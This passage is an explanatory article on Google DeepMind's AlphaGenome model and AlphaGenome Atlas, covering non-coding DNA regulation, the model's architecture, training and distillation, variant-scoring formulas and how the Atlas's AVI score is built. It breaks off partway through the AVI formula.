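# AlphaGenome and AlphaGenome Atlas, Google DeepMind's tools for predicting the effects of DNA changes

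## The genetics behind the tools and what Google presented

AlphaGenome and AlphaGenome Atlas are research tools built by Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory, to predict what a small change in DNA does inside a cell. Lindsey Lanquist's *How genome mapping can help researchers better understand disease*, published on Google's blog on 17 November 2026, presented them to general readers. In the article, part of the "Ask a Scientist" series, a DeepMind research scientist explains the tools' potential.

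AlphaGenome is a model that takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts how active its genes are, along with several other things that a laboratory could measure there. A researcher can run the same stretch with one letter changed, and the difference between the two predictions estimates the effect of the change. The Atlas is a database of these estimates. DeepMind computed them in advance for every possible single-letter change in the human genome and gave each change a score, so a geneticist with a long list of candidates can look them up on a website and start with the highest-scoring ones.

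### Genes, proteins and the other 98%

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The chain has two strands, and each letter on one strand pairs with a fixed partner on the other, so a stretch of DNA has the same length whether it is measured in letters, bases or base pairs. One full set of human DNA, the genome, has about 3 billion letters. Most cells carry two sets, one from each parent.

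A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and the standard human genome. The simplest kind is the single-nucleotide variant (SNV), a change of one letter into another. The letter in the standard genome is the reference allele, and the letter that replaces it is the alternative allele. The standard genome is just the sequence researchers agreed to compare against, so the reference allele is not necessarily the healthier or more common one.

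A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, a related molecule. For the genes that matter most here, the cell then uses the RNA as a template for building a protein. A gene's expression is how much RNA a cell makes from it, and this varies widely between tissues. For example, a liver cell and a nerve cell hold the same DNA and differ mainly in which genes they express.

Before a cell makes a protein from the RNA copy of a gene, it usually splices the copy, cutting out long stretches that do not belong in the final message and joining what remains. Short sequences at the boundaries of these stretches mark where to cut, so one changed letter can destroy a boundary or create a false one. In *AlphaGenome*, the post that first announced the model, Avsec and Latysheva (2025) name spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis among the diseases that splicing errors can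 cause.

Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Biologists can read this part, called coding DNA, fairly well because they have known for decades which three-letter sequences specify which amino acids, the links in a protein chain. In sickle-cell disease, for example, a T replaces an A in the gene for beta-globin, part of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in the blood. This changes one amino acid, which makes the haemoglobin stick together and deform the red blood cells.

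The remaining 98% or so is non-coding DNA. Some of it lies within genes, including the pieces that splicing removes. Part of it controls when and where genes are active, and there is no table for decoding this part. Kohli and Avsec (2026) understate the problem when they write in *AlphaGenome Atlas*, Google's short post on the database, that scientists have "only limited knowledge" of it.

### How DNA outside a gene controls it

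The control works through proteins called transcription factors, which attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. Each kind binds best to certain short sequences, or motifs. Some motifs lie in the promoter, the stretch just before a gene where the copying machinery assembles. Others lie in enhancers, control regions that can raise a gene's expression from far away because the DNA folds and brings the two close together. Zimmer (2026), reporting on AlphaGenome for the New York Times, gives the distances as thousands or even millions of letters.

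Cells wind their DNA around proteins, tightly in some places and loosely in others, and a transcription factor generally has trouble reaching a motif in a tightly packed stretch. Chromatin accessibility, or how open a stretch is, differs between cell types, which is one reason the same enhancer can work in blood and do nothing in skin.

The beta-globin gene also shows how a single letter outside the coding sequence can cause disease. Some people have a G in place of a C in the promoter, 87 letters before the point where copying starts. The protein that the gene encodes is normal, so the coding sequence doesn't reveal the fault. But the C belongs to a motif for a transcription factor that red blood cells need to copy the gene into RNA at the full rate, and the factor binds poorly when the C is replaced by a G. The cell then makes less RNA and so less beta-globin. A person with two copies of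 the gene weakened in this way has beta-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia.

A variant can also create a new motif, even much farther from the gene. In some patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a cancer of immature white blood cells, the cancer cells carry extra DNA letters about 7,500 letters from a gene called *TAL1*. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) examine one such case in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, in which the sequence ACG replaces a C in the reference genome. The new letters form a motif for the transcription factor MYB, and *TAL1* becomes more active. AlphaGenome reproduced this chain of events from the sequence, but cancer researchers had already worked it out, so the case is a check on the model, not a discovery. The Atlas doesn't include this mutation because it stores only swaps of one letter for another.

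Searching the genome for every motif and flagging any variant that breaks one is not a reliable way to find the dangerous variants, mainly because motifs are short. If the four letters were equally common and in random order, a given six-letter sequence would appear about once in every 4,096 letters (4 multiplied by itself six times), or some 730,000 times along the genome. A transcription factor occupies only a fraction of the places that match its motif. Which ones it occupies depends on the neighbouring motifs, on accessibility and on the cell type, so a useful prediction has to take the surrounding sequence into account. AlphaGenome takes a long input for this reason. Žiga Avsec, who leads the project, told the Taipei Times (2026) that sequences of up to a million letters were "required to understand the full regulatory environment of a single gene". However, a million-letter window centred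 on a gene reaches only half a million letters to either side, and by Zimmer's figures some control regions are farther away.

### Nine billion possible changes

At each of the genome's 3 billion positions, any of three other letters could replace the reference letter, which makes about 9 billion possible SNVs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), the longer launch announcement, calls testing each of them in the laboratory "practically impossible". A complete set of experiments would also have to test each variant in each of the human body's hundreds of cell types, because a variant with no effect in one may matter a good deal in another.

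Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe the limits of the available experiments in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. A reporter assay places a piece of regulatory DNA next to a marker gene and measures the marker's activity. Laboratories can run many of these assays at once, but the DNA is removed from its natural surroundings, including the packing that determines whether proteins can reach it. Editing the DNA in place in a living cell keeps those surroundings, but it works for only a limited number of places in the genome and only in cell types that are practical to edit.

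Computation is far cheaper, though not free at this scale. Avsec and Latysheva report that AlphaGenome can score one variant on all of its outputs in a second. At that rate, scoring nine billion variants one after another would take about 285 years. Covering the whole genome therefore requires many processors running in parallel, so it clearly makes sense to do the work once and publish the results.

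Most of the 9 billion changes probably do very little, but the ones that matter are mixed in with them, largely in the non-coding part of the genome, which biologists understand least. According to Avsec and colleagues, more than 98% of the genetic variation observed so far in people is non-coding. Variants that fell at random would give much the same figure, since about 98% of the genome is non-coding. The more important finding is that most of the variants that studies have associated with human traits and diseases are also non-coding, as both Google DeepMind's announcement and Gayoso and colleagues point out. Changes to the protein code can't explain those associations, so it is natural to look for an effect on gene regulation.

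### Causal variants and their neighbours

Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many thousands of people to find variants that are more frequent in those who have a disease, or that correlate with a trait such as height. A variant associated with a disease or trait does not necessarily cause it. Biologists want to find the causal variant, but the studies usually identify a group of neighbouring variants that includes it, without showing which one it is.

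This is because parents pass on chromosomes in long blocks, so variants that lie close together tend to stay together over many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. Suppose variant A raises the risk of a disease and variant B, 2,000 letters away, does nothing. If everyone carries either both variants or neither, a study that finds A in 30% of patients and 20% of healthy volunteers will find B in the same percentages. Recruiting more such people will not show which variant raises the risk. To find out, researchers need data from people who carry one variant without the other, and such people may be very rare when the variants are close together.

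Statisticians can narrow down the candidates with fine-mapping, which uses the imperfect correlation between variants to estimate each one's probability of being causal. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a 2026 study of an inflammatory disease of the spine, used fine-mapping before AlphaGenome. The researchers ran four fine-mapping methods and kept variants that at least three of them gave a probability above one half. They chose five of these, with reported probabilities from 0.75 to 1.0, and then ran AlphaGenome on both alleles of each to generate hypotheses about how the change might act.

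Laboratory work gives some idea of how many neighbouring variants have no effect. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* describes a reporter assay of DNA from regions associated with severe illness. Of 166 variants in sequences that were active in the assay, 29 changed the level of activity. Some of the other 137 may still have an effect in another cell type, or in their natural place in the chromosome, so the split is rough.

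With a model that predicts from sequence, a researcher can test variants A and B separately, even though they are usually inherited together. The researcher changes A and leaves B as it was, then does the reverse, and compares the predictions. Linkage disequilibrium does not affect that comparison, which is probably the best reason to expect such a model to add something that larger association studies cannot. The model also helps with rare variants, which too few people carry for association studies to have enough statistical power.

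However, AlphaGenome predicts only a variant's effects on molecules. A variant may well change the expression of a gene without making anyone ill, and traits and diseases also depend on development and environment, which AlphaGenome does not model. Avsec told Scientific American in January 2026 that predicting from the genome how a disease shows itself is extremely hard, and that the model is "not able to magically predict that".

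A patient with a rare inherited disease may have no large group of fellow patients to be compared with, so researchers may have only the genomes of that patient or family to search. Google DeepMind describes this as looking for a few causal variants among thousands of candidates. Researchers need a ranking that puts the right candidate near enough to the top for somebody to test it, and the Atlas's single score is designed for this kind of work.

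### From Enformer to the November 2026 post

According to Zimmer, DeepMind began working on the problem in 2019. Its first result was Enformer, a 2021 model that predicts gene expression from DNA sequence. Enformer gives its output in blocks of 128 letters, which is too coarse to show details such as the exact location of a splice. AlphaMissense followed in 2023 and, according to Google (2025), predicts which variants in protein-coding regions are more likely to cause disease.

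AlphaGenome appeared as a preview on 25 June 2025. Researchers could send it sequences over the internet for non-commercial work, but could not yet download the model. On 28 January 2026, *Nature* published the paper by Avsec and colleagues, and DeepMind released the model for researchers to download. By then more than 3,000 scientists had used the online service, which was handling about a million requests a day, according to company figures in SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). Kelley, a researcher at Google's sister company Calico, had worked with the authors on an earlier model but not on this one. Kelley told *Scientific American* that AlphaGenome was "incremental but real progress" and singled out the length of sequence it can handle as a major piece of engineering.

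The Atlas followed on 8 September 2026. On 11 November, *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) announced the successor model, which is intended to make predictions for particular human cell types. Lanquist's post came out six days later, and its one-line summary mentions AlphaGenome and the Atlas but not AlphaGenome 2. DeepMind used the first AlphaGenome model to compute the Atlas's regulatory predictions.

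## How AlphaGenome predicts the effect of a DNA change

Google DeepMind trained AlphaGenome to predict laboratory measurements from a DNA sequence. Its training did not use a list of variants and their known effects. The predicted effect of a variant is the difference between the model's predictions for the sequence with and without the variant. Avsec and colleagues call AlphaGenome a sequence-to-function model. It takes DNA as input and outputs genome tracks, which are rows of values along the DNA that give, for example, how much RNA a tissue makes from each position.

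One example is a change from A to C at position 36,201,698 of chromosome 22. People with the C tend to have less RNA from a nearby gene, *APOL4*. This variant is also the preset example in Google DeepMind's tutorial for new users, *Scoring and visualizing a single variant*. It is simple enough to follow from the raw sequence to the final score.

### What earlier models gave up

A model that predicts the effect of such a change should ideally take in a long stretch of DNA, because the control regions of a gene can be far away from it. It also needs a fine-grained output, because a single letter can determine where the cell splices an RNA. Earlier models offered one or the other, mostly because doing both took too much computing power. SpliceAI, which predicts splice sites, gives a value for every letter but takes in 10,000 letters at most. Enformer takes in about 200,000 letters and Borzoi,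 a later model from Calico, about 500,000. However, Enformer gives only one value for every 128 letters and Borzoi one for every 32, which is too coarse to locate the exact boundary of a splice.

Developers also had to choose between breadth and specialisation. SpliceAI covers only splicing, and ChromBPNet covers local chromatin accessibility. A researcher who picks one of them must first guess how the variant acts, since ChromBPNet can easily miss a variant that ruins a splice site without changing accessibility. Enformer and Borzoi predict many kinds of measurement at once, but general models can perform worse than specialised ones, particularly on splicing. Even SpliceAI predicts only where the cell can cut an RNA, not which two ends it then joins.

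AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts 11 types of output, several at single-letter resolution. Avsec and colleagues justify the input length by noting that 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer-gene pairs lie within a million letters of each other. This figure slightly overstates the model's reach, since a window centred on the variant extends only half a million letters in each direction.

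### From a million letters to 5,930 tracks

For the chromosome 22 variant, the input runs from position 35,677,410 to 36,725,986. Google DeepMind uses this interval in the sample code on the model card, the technical summary that accompanies the downloadable model. The interval contains 1,048,576 (2^20) letters, a convenient length because the model halves it repeatedly.

A neural network works on numbers, so the software turns each DNA letter into four numbers, a single 1 and three 0s. This is called one-hot encoding. A becomes 1,0,0,0 and C becomes 0,1,0,0, so changing an A to a C alters only two of the roughly 4.2 million input numbers. A separate input specifies whether the DNA is human or mouse.

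Processing a sequence this long in single-letter detail takes a lot of memory. The first layer alone produces 768 numbers for each letter, or about 800 million in total. During the first stage of training, the developers therefore split the sequence into eight chunks of 131,072 letters and gave each chunk to a separate processor core. Each core also received 1,024 letters from the chunk on either side, so that a motif at a boundary stayed whole. The finished model runs on a single graphics processor without splitting the sequence.

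The first part of the network, the encoder, consists of convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, along the sequence and computes a weighted sum at each position. The filters in the first layer are 15 letters wide, enough to cover many motifs, and each responds to a different pattern. Training sets the weights, which determine the pattern each filter responds to.

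After each stage, the encoder keeps only the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the length. Seven halvings reduce 1,048,576 positions to 8,192. Each remaining position represents a block of 128 letters, summarised by 1,536 numbers. Avsec and colleagues give these dimensions in their June 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper with the full methods.

Convolutions combine information only over short distances, so they can't connect a promoter with an enhancer 100,000 letters away. The middle part of the network makes these long-range connections with nine transformer blocks. For each of the 8,192 positions, a block computes how relevant every other position is, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information at those positions. The numbers for the promoter can then depend on what is at the enhancer. The amount of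 computation in this step grows with the square of the number of positions. The 8,192 positions make about 67 million pairs, while the original million letters would make more than a trillion, so the encoder has to compress the sequence first.

The model also builds a grid of 512 by 512 cells, each representing a pair of 2,048-letter stretches of the sequence. It uses the grid to predict contact maps, which show how often two stretches of DNA touch in the folded chromosome. The grid also adjusts the weights in the transformer blocks, so a prediction about folding can affect which distant positions the model uses in its predictions for a gene.

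The 128-letter blocks are too coarse for predicting splicing, so the decoder restores single-letter detail. It doubles the number of positions seven times, each time adding the values that the encoder stored at the same level of detail. This design is called a U-Net because the encoder and decoder form the two arms of a U, with the stored values passing between them. The final numbers for each letter combine the exact local sequence with context from the whole window.

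The last layers, called output heads, convert these numbers into tracks. For most outputs, the head computes little more than a weighted sum. Splice junctions need a more complicated head because each junction connects a donor site, where the stretch that the cell removes begins, to an acceptor site, where it ends. This head combines the numbers for both sites to compute how often cells in each tissue join them. The whole model has about 450 million adjustable weights.

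A track is usually one type of measurement in one tissue or cell type. The preprint gives the following counts.

| Output type | What it describes | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Letters per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq | Amount of RNA from each position | 667 | 173 | 1 |
| CAGE | Where RNA copies start, and how many | 546 | 188 | 1 |
| PRO-cap | Starts of RNA copies still in production | 12 | 0 | 1 |
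| DNase-seq | Accessibility, from an enzyme that cuts open DNA | 305 | 67 | 1 |
| ATAC-seq | Accessibility, from an enzyme that inserts into open DNA | 167 | 18 | 1 |
| Splice sites | Whether a letter is a donor or an acceptor | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | How often the cell uses a site | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | How often a donor and an acceptor join | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Histone modifications | Chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
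| Transcription factor binding | Where a given factor attaches | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
| Contact maps | Which stretches of DNA touch | 28 | 8 | 2,048 |

A little over half of the human tracks (3,169 of 5,930) have single-letter resolution. Transcription factor binding, the type with the most tracks, has coarser resolution. The input is always letter by letter, so a one-letter change still affects the coarser outputs, but the model can't place the effect as precisely.

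AlphaGenome predicts all the tracks for a species at once, without taking a tissue as an input. It has no track for a cell type that was missing from the training data. AlphaGenome 2 loosens this restriction by accepting data on a cell type as an input.

### Training on the reference genome

The measurements came from four public projects. ENCODE supplied most of the measurement types, including accessibility, histone modifications and transcription factor binding. GTEx, the Genotype–Tissue Expression project, added RNA data from human tissues. The CAGE data came from FANTOM5 and the contact maps from 4D Nucleome. Google DeepMind has released the training data except for the GTEx data, which it left out for licensing reasons.

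For ENCODE's RNA, histone and binding data, the developers selected samples that had not been treated with drugs or other stimuli, so the tracks mostly describe cells in an ordinary state. A variant that matters only during an infection, for example, may have no visible effect in these tracks.

The DNA input in this first stage was always the human or mouse reference genome, even though the people and cell lines measured had variants of their own. For each GTEx tissue, the developers averaged the RNA data over all the donors they used. The model therefore never trained on two versions of the same stretch of human DNA with different measured results. It had to learn the effect of a letter by comparing different places in the genome. For example, many accessible places contain a certain motif, and places where one letter of the motif is different tend to be closed. Using the model on variants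 assumes that the same pattern holds when one letter changes and the DNA around it stays the same. This assumption is reasonable, but the training data can't confirm it.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predicted tracks are from the measured ones. For RNA, accessibility and binding tracks, the developers divided the window into eight segments and computed this loss for each:

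loss = (P − T ln P) / L − 5 Σ tᵢ ln(pᵢ / P)

Here pᵢ and tᵢ are the predicted and measured values at position i, and P and T are their totals over the segment's L positions. The first part is smallest when the predicted total equals the measured total, and the second when each position has the right share of the total. A model that predicts the right amount of RNA but in the wrong places still has a high loss. For RNA-seq, an extra term with a small weight rewards the model for getting the differences between tissues right.

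The developers used two methods to get more varied training examples from one genome. They shifted each window at random by up to 1,024 letters. Half of the time, they also replaced the sequence with its reverse complement, which is the sequence read along the other strand, so that GATTC becomes GAATC. Both sequences represent the same DNA, so their correct tracks differ only in direction.

A model with 450 million weights could memorise parts of the genome. To check for this, the developers divided the genome into eight sections, trained on six, used one to guide design choices and kept the last for the final test. They did this with four different splits. Million-letter windows overlap easily, so they also dropped any test window that shared DNA with a training window. One training run took about four hours and, according to the launch post by Avsec and Latysheva, used half as much computation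 as training the original Enformer.

### Sixty-four teachers and one student

The developers trained the model that scores variants in a second stage, separately from these test models. They first trained 64 more copies on all eight sections of the genome to serve as teachers. They then trained a new model with the same design, the student, to reproduce the teachers' predictions, a method called distillation.

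The student was trained on altered copies of the reference genome rather than the plain sequence. In each window, the developers replaced 4% of the letters, about 42,000, with randomly chosen ones. They also made an average of one insertion, deletion or inversion per window, of up to 20 letters. No laboratory has measured what these altered sequences do, so the student learned from the teachers' predictions instead. Each of 64 graphics processors held a different teacher, and at every step the student's weights changed by the average of the 64 corrections. The training took about three days.

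Distillation probably helps with variants mainly because a variant's effect is usually a small difference between two nearly equal predictions. An error that would hardly matter in either prediction can be larger than that difference. Each teacher has some errors of its own, and averaging over 64 teachers cancels many of them. Unlike the teachers, the student was also trained on randomly mutated sequences, and Avsec and colleagues found that it predicted variant effects less well without those mutations. A researcher needs to run only the student to get roughly what an average over 64 teachers would give. However, distillation can't fix errors common to all the teachers, which share one design and one set of data.

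### From two predictions to a score

To score the chromosome 22 variant, the software runs the student once with the A and once with the C, keeping the rest of the window the same. This produces two complete sets of tracks. The software then reduces each pair of tracks to a single number, using a formula that depends on the type of output. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* gives the formulas. That page now describes AlphaGenome 2, but the preprint describes the same kinds of score for the first model.

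For gene expression, the software averages the predicted RNA over the gene's exons, the pieces that remain after splicing. The score is the log fold change between the two alleles:

score = log(mean with alternative + 0.001) − log(mean with reference + 0.001)

The documentation writes "log" here and "log2" elsewhere, so this is presumably the natural logarithm.

In a made-up example, the average over the exons is 4 with the reference letter and 1 with the alternative letter. The score is log(1.001) − log(4.001), or about −1.39. A rise from 1 to 4 would give +1.39. A fall from 400 to 100 would also give −1.39, because the score depends on the ratio of the two averages, so the same proportional change gives nearly the same score in a highly active gene and a less active one. The 0.001 added to each average matters only for genes with almost no RNA, where it keeps meaningless changes from producing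 large scores. For example, if the average rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the score is 0.09, but without the 0.001 it would be 0.69.

The software computes this score for every RNA track and every gene that lies entirely within the window. A long gene that extends beyond the window gets no score, even if the variant is close to it.

Accessibility has no gene attached to it, so the software looks at the 501 letters centred on the variant and adds up the predicted signal there:

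score = log2((sum with alternative + 1) / (sum with reference + 1))

A score of −1 means that the signal has roughly halved. The same window and formula apply to transcription factor binding. For histone modifications, the window is 2,001 letters wide because these marks can spread over a longer stretch. A narrow window makes sense for local effects, but the accessibility score does not capture an enhancer opening or closing 10,000 letters away. A researcher could still find that change by plotting the predicted tracks.

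For splicing, the software takes the largest absolute difference between the two predictions anywhere in the gene. Averaging over a gene 100,000 letters long would almost erase the effect of losing one splice site. The software calculates one score from the probability that a letter is a splice site and another from how often the cell uses the site. For junctions, it takes the largest absolute change in the logarithm of the predicted count. These scores have no sign, so they don't show whether the variant destroyed a real site or created a false one.

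Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* recommends adding the three scores together. The junction score can reach about 5, while the other two can't exceed 1, so the developers divide the junction score by 5 first. In another example with invented numbers, a variant that lowers a site's probability by 0.85 and its usage by 0.75, and changes a junction's log count by 2.5, scores 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.1.

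Insertions and deletions shift every letter that follows, so the software realigns the two predictions before comparing them. It treats deleted letters as having no signal and represents an inserted stretch by its highest predicted value.

### Raw scores and quantile scores

These formulas produce raw scores. One variant gets thousands of them, and they are hard to compare. An accessibility score of −1 and a splicing score of 2.1 are on different scales, and even two tracks of the same type can differ in how much a typical variant changes them.

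For the first AlphaGenome model, the developers added a quantile score, which shows where a variant ranks among common variants on the same track. As a comparison group, they scored 348,126 SNVs on chromosome 22, each with a frequency above 1% in at least one ancestry group. Strongly harmful variants rarely become common, so most of the group should have mild effects.

For scores without a sign, the quantile score is the fraction of common variants with a lower score, from 0 to 1. For scores with a sign, the developers rescale this fraction, p, to 2p − 1, which runs from −1 to +1 and puts the middle of the common variants at 0. A variant that scores higher than 99% of common variants therefore has a quantile score of 0.99 for splicing, which is unsigned, but 0.98 for expression, which is signed. This difference is easy to overlook when setting a cut-off.

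When a variant's effect is more extreme than those of nearly all common variants, its quantile score is practically 1 or −1, and only the raw score can separate a strong effect from an even stronger one. On a track where common variants do almost nothing, even a tiny effect can have a very high quantile score. It is sensible to look at both scores, which the sample output in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* lists side by side. AlphaGenome 2 reports only raw scores, according to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*.

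Neither number measures how certain a prediction is, so a quantile score of 0.99 does not mean there is a 99% probability that the effect is real. Avsec and colleagues say that estimates of certainty would help make the predictions easier to interpret.

### Which letters a prediction depends on

A score doesn't show why the model predicts an effect. To investigate this, researchers can use in silico mutagenesis, in which they change DNA letters one at a time on a computer and record how the predictions change.

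Researchers first choose one score, such as the expression of a certain gene in a certain tissue. At each position in a short stretch of DNA, they replace the letter with each of the three others and score each change. The original letter's contribution is the average of these three scores with the sign reversed. For example, if the three replacements score −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5, the original letter contributes +1.2, which means it supports expression. A letter that makes no difference gets a value near zero. In a plot where the height of each letter shows its contribution, a motif appears as a run of tall letters, which researchers can look up in a catalogue of known motifs.

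Running in silico mutagenesis on both the reference and the altered sequence shows whether a variant breaks a motif or creates one. Avsec and colleagues did this for the leukaemia mutation near *TAL1*. In the reference sequence, no change within 40 letters of the site had any predicted effect on the gene. In the mutated sequence, changes to the new MYB motif did, as the earlier laboratory work would suggest. So did changes to a nearby motif of a kind that binds the ETS family of transcription factors. Nobody knows yet what this second motif does. The procedure shows which letters the model's prediction depends on, but an experiment is needed to show whether the cell depends on the same letters.

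### The result for chromosome 22

For the change from A to C at position 36,201,698, AlphaGenome's raw expression score for *APOL4* is −1.52 in the sigmoid colon, the last bend of the large intestine. If the score uses the natural logarithm, the predicted amount of RNA with the C is about 22% of the amount with the A. The quantile score is −1.00, so hardly any common variant has a more negative score on this track.

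As AlphaGenome predicts, *APOL4* is less active in GTEx donors with the C, with an estimated effect of −0.709. Fine-mapping gives a probability above 0.9 that this variant, rather than a neighbouring one, is the cause. AlphaGenome's prediction and the GTEx estimate are on different scales, so the twofold difference between them doesn't show that the model overestimates the effect. When the developers test the model on many such variants, they compare the predicted and measured effects by direction and by order of size.

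In silico mutagenesis of the 20 letters around the variant suggests that, with the A, they form the motif of a splice donor site, and that the C disrupts it. The cell would then splice the RNA incorrectly and end up with less of it. So the variant, which geneticists know for its effect on expression, may well act through splicing, and a model that predicted only accessibility could have missed this.

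The student trained on this part of chromosome 22, but memorisation doesn't explain the match, because the GTEx colon track averages donors with either letter and so contains no separate values for A and C. Still, this is a single case that the developers picked to illustrate the method.

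## How the Atlas was built and how it ranks variants

Google DeepMind built the Atlas by using AlphaGenome to compare the reference and alternative alleles of every possible SNV in the human genome. Most of the Atlas consists of the resulting predictions of molecular effects, thousands for each variant. A separate, much smaller model combines a summary of these predictions with other information to produce the AVI score. Cheng, Taylor and colleagues (2026) describe both steps in a preprint, and the genomics website Switzerland Omics (2026) published a detailed account of the preprint the day after the launch.

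### Nine billion runs of the model

*Incorporating LLM Embeddings for Variation Across the Human Genome* (2025) counts 8,812,917,339 possible SNVs, three at each of about 2.94 billion positions. Each change needs its own model run, but many variants in the same window can share one prediction for the reference sequence. Scanning a stretch of DNA therefore takes about three model runs per letter, according to Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools*, the documentation for a set of research tools from Harvard Medical School.

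AlphaGenome takes about one second per variant, so 10,000 processors would need about ten days to process all the SNVs. Without the distilled student model, Google DeepMind would have had to average the predictions of 64 teachers for each variant, which would have taken the same processors almost two years.

Few university laboratories could do even the version that needs less computing. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* describes the free online service as unsuitable for more than a million predictions. If each variant counts as one prediction, a million would cover all the SNVs in about 330,000 letters, or roughly 0.01% of the genome. Mafalda Dias and Jonathan Frazer, computational biologists at Spain's Centre for Genomic Regulation, say that researchers studying rare diseases usually rely on less demanding models, because running one like AlphaGenome across the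 whole genome is impractical for most of them (Wen Lele, 2026, in the newspaper *China Science Daily*).

The Atlas also covers more than 100 million short insertions and deletions that researchers have observed in people. Agentpedia (2026), in a guide to the database, names three sources for them: gnomAD, a public collection of variants from many sequencing projects, and two large health studies, the UK Biobank and the American All of Us programme. Including every possible insertion would have been impractical. About a million different ten-letter sequences could each appear at any of the genome's 2.94 billion positions, which makes about 3 million billion possible insertions of that length alone.

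Because the list includes only observed variants, it may lack an insertion that a doctor is the first to find in a patient. The leukaemia mutation near *TAL1* arises in the cancer cells, so the Atlas would include it only if someone in the population data also carried it. For a missing variant, a researcher has to run AlphaGenome itself.

An average variant has about 27,000 predictions in the Atlas, although AlphaGenome has only 5,930 human tracks. This is partly because the software scores expression separately for every gene in the window, so a window with ten genes gets 6,670 scores from the 667 RNA tracks. The total also includes about 12,000 "active-allele" scores, which record the strength of the signal from whichever allele produces more of it, rather than the difference between the alleles. These scores help researchers distinguish a change in a highly active control region from an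 equally large proportional change in a region with almost no activity.

The Atlas contains 27,000 predictions for each of 8.8 billion variants, or about 240 trillion numbers. At four bytes each, a common size for such values, they would take up just under a petabyte (a million gigabytes), which agrees with the size Google DeepMind gives. The company says this is more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold Database, its collection of predicted protein structures, but Scientific American describes the Atlas as "far less accurate" than that database.

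Each Atlas prediction describes the effect of a single change to the reference genome. People carry millions of differences from that reference, and some of them interact. For example, one variant might weaken a splice site, and a nearby variant that would be harmless alone might then disable it. Avsec acknowledges in Wen's report that the Atlas can't directly capture such combinations, although statistical methods can try to account for them. A researcher who suspects such a combination can give AlphaGenome the patient's own sequence for that region.

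### What a researcher gets back

Most users don't need the whole petabyte. According to Switzerland Omics, the file with the AVI scores of all SNVs is 88.5 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop. A file of splicing scores takes another 20.6 gigabytes, and one that breaks down each AVI score by its causes takes 283.9 gigabytes. Researchers can also look up variants on the website or from their own programs. Looking up stored results is much faster than running the model. As a rough indication, Zitnik Lab's tools let a user scan up to 10,000 letters of DNA at a time in the Atlas, but only 500 if AlphaGenome has to compute new predictions.

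In *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026), a paper about AI agents that interpret variants, researchers looked up rs6983267 in the Atlas. Association studies have linked this common variant to colorectal cancer. The Atlas returned 1,617 predictions for transcription factor binding alone, one for each of AlphaGenome's human tracks of that type. The largest predicted change was for FOXA1, which agreed with a database of measured differences in binding between alleles. However, the researchers did not use the Atlas's predictions in their system's decisions, and they noted that the values depended substantially on the cell sample.

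Nobody can read that many values for each of several thousand candidate variants. Dhavi Hariharan, a product manager at DeepMind, says in Wen's report that users kept asking for a single score to help them decide whether to examine a variant more closely.

### The inputs to the AVI score

The model that computes the AVI score takes 18 numbers for each variant. Switzerland Omics lists them as follows.

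| Input | Count | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome predictions | 10 | Effects on accessibility (DNase-seq and ATAC-seq), transcription factor binding, histone modifications, the start of RNA copies (CAGE and PRO-cap), the amount of RNA, where the RNA ends, splicing, and contacts between stretches of DNA |
| AlphaMissense | 1 | How damaging a change of one amino acid is likely to be |
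| Protein-disruption flags | 3 | Whether the variant cuts the protein short or garbles it, removes its start signal, or removes its stop signal |
| Conservation | 2 | How little this position has changed during evolution |
| Insertion and deletion flags | 2 | Whether the variant inserts or deletes letters |

To turn AlphaGenome's thousands of predictions into ten of the AVI score's inputs, the developers reduced all the predictions of each type to a single value, which discarded the information on tissues. A variant therefore has one AVI score rather than a separate score for each tissue, and a researcher who wants to know which tissues it acts in has to go back to the underlying predictions.

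The conservation inputs come from two comparisons of mammal genomes, one covering 470 species and the other 241. If a letter has stayed the same in humans, mice and whales for tens of millions of years, animals in which it changed probably had fewer surviving young. Conservation can therefore show that a letter matters even when nobody knows what it does. For example, it can reveal a position that matters only in the embryo, even if AlphaGenome has no track for the right embryonic cells. But conservation doesn't reveal the mechanism, and it can miss control regions that evolved recently in humans. It also doesn't distinguish between the three possible changes at a position, whereas AlphaGenome can give a different prediction for each.

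Because the AVI score combines AlphaGenome's predictions with other inputs, a good result for the score does not necessarily mean that AlphaGenome performed well. Switzerland Omics makes this point about the studies that use the score. It applies most clearly to variants in coding DNA, where AlphaMissense and the protein-disruption flags provide much of the information.

Errors in AlphaGenome's predictions can also carry over into the score. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) reports that the relation between AlphaGenome's raw scores and measured effects varies with distance. If so, two variants with equally strong effects, one beside a gene and one in a remote enhancer, could have quite different raw scores going into the AVI calculation. Training can only partly correct for this because distance is not among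 the 18 inputs.

### Combining the inputs

A simple way to combine the inputs would be to multiply each by a fixed weight and add up the results. The trouble with fixed weights is that the same evidence can matter more for one variant than for another. The AVI model therefore adds a second set of weights, which a small neural network computes afresh for each variant:

raw score = Σ (gᵢ + vᵢ) xᵢ + b

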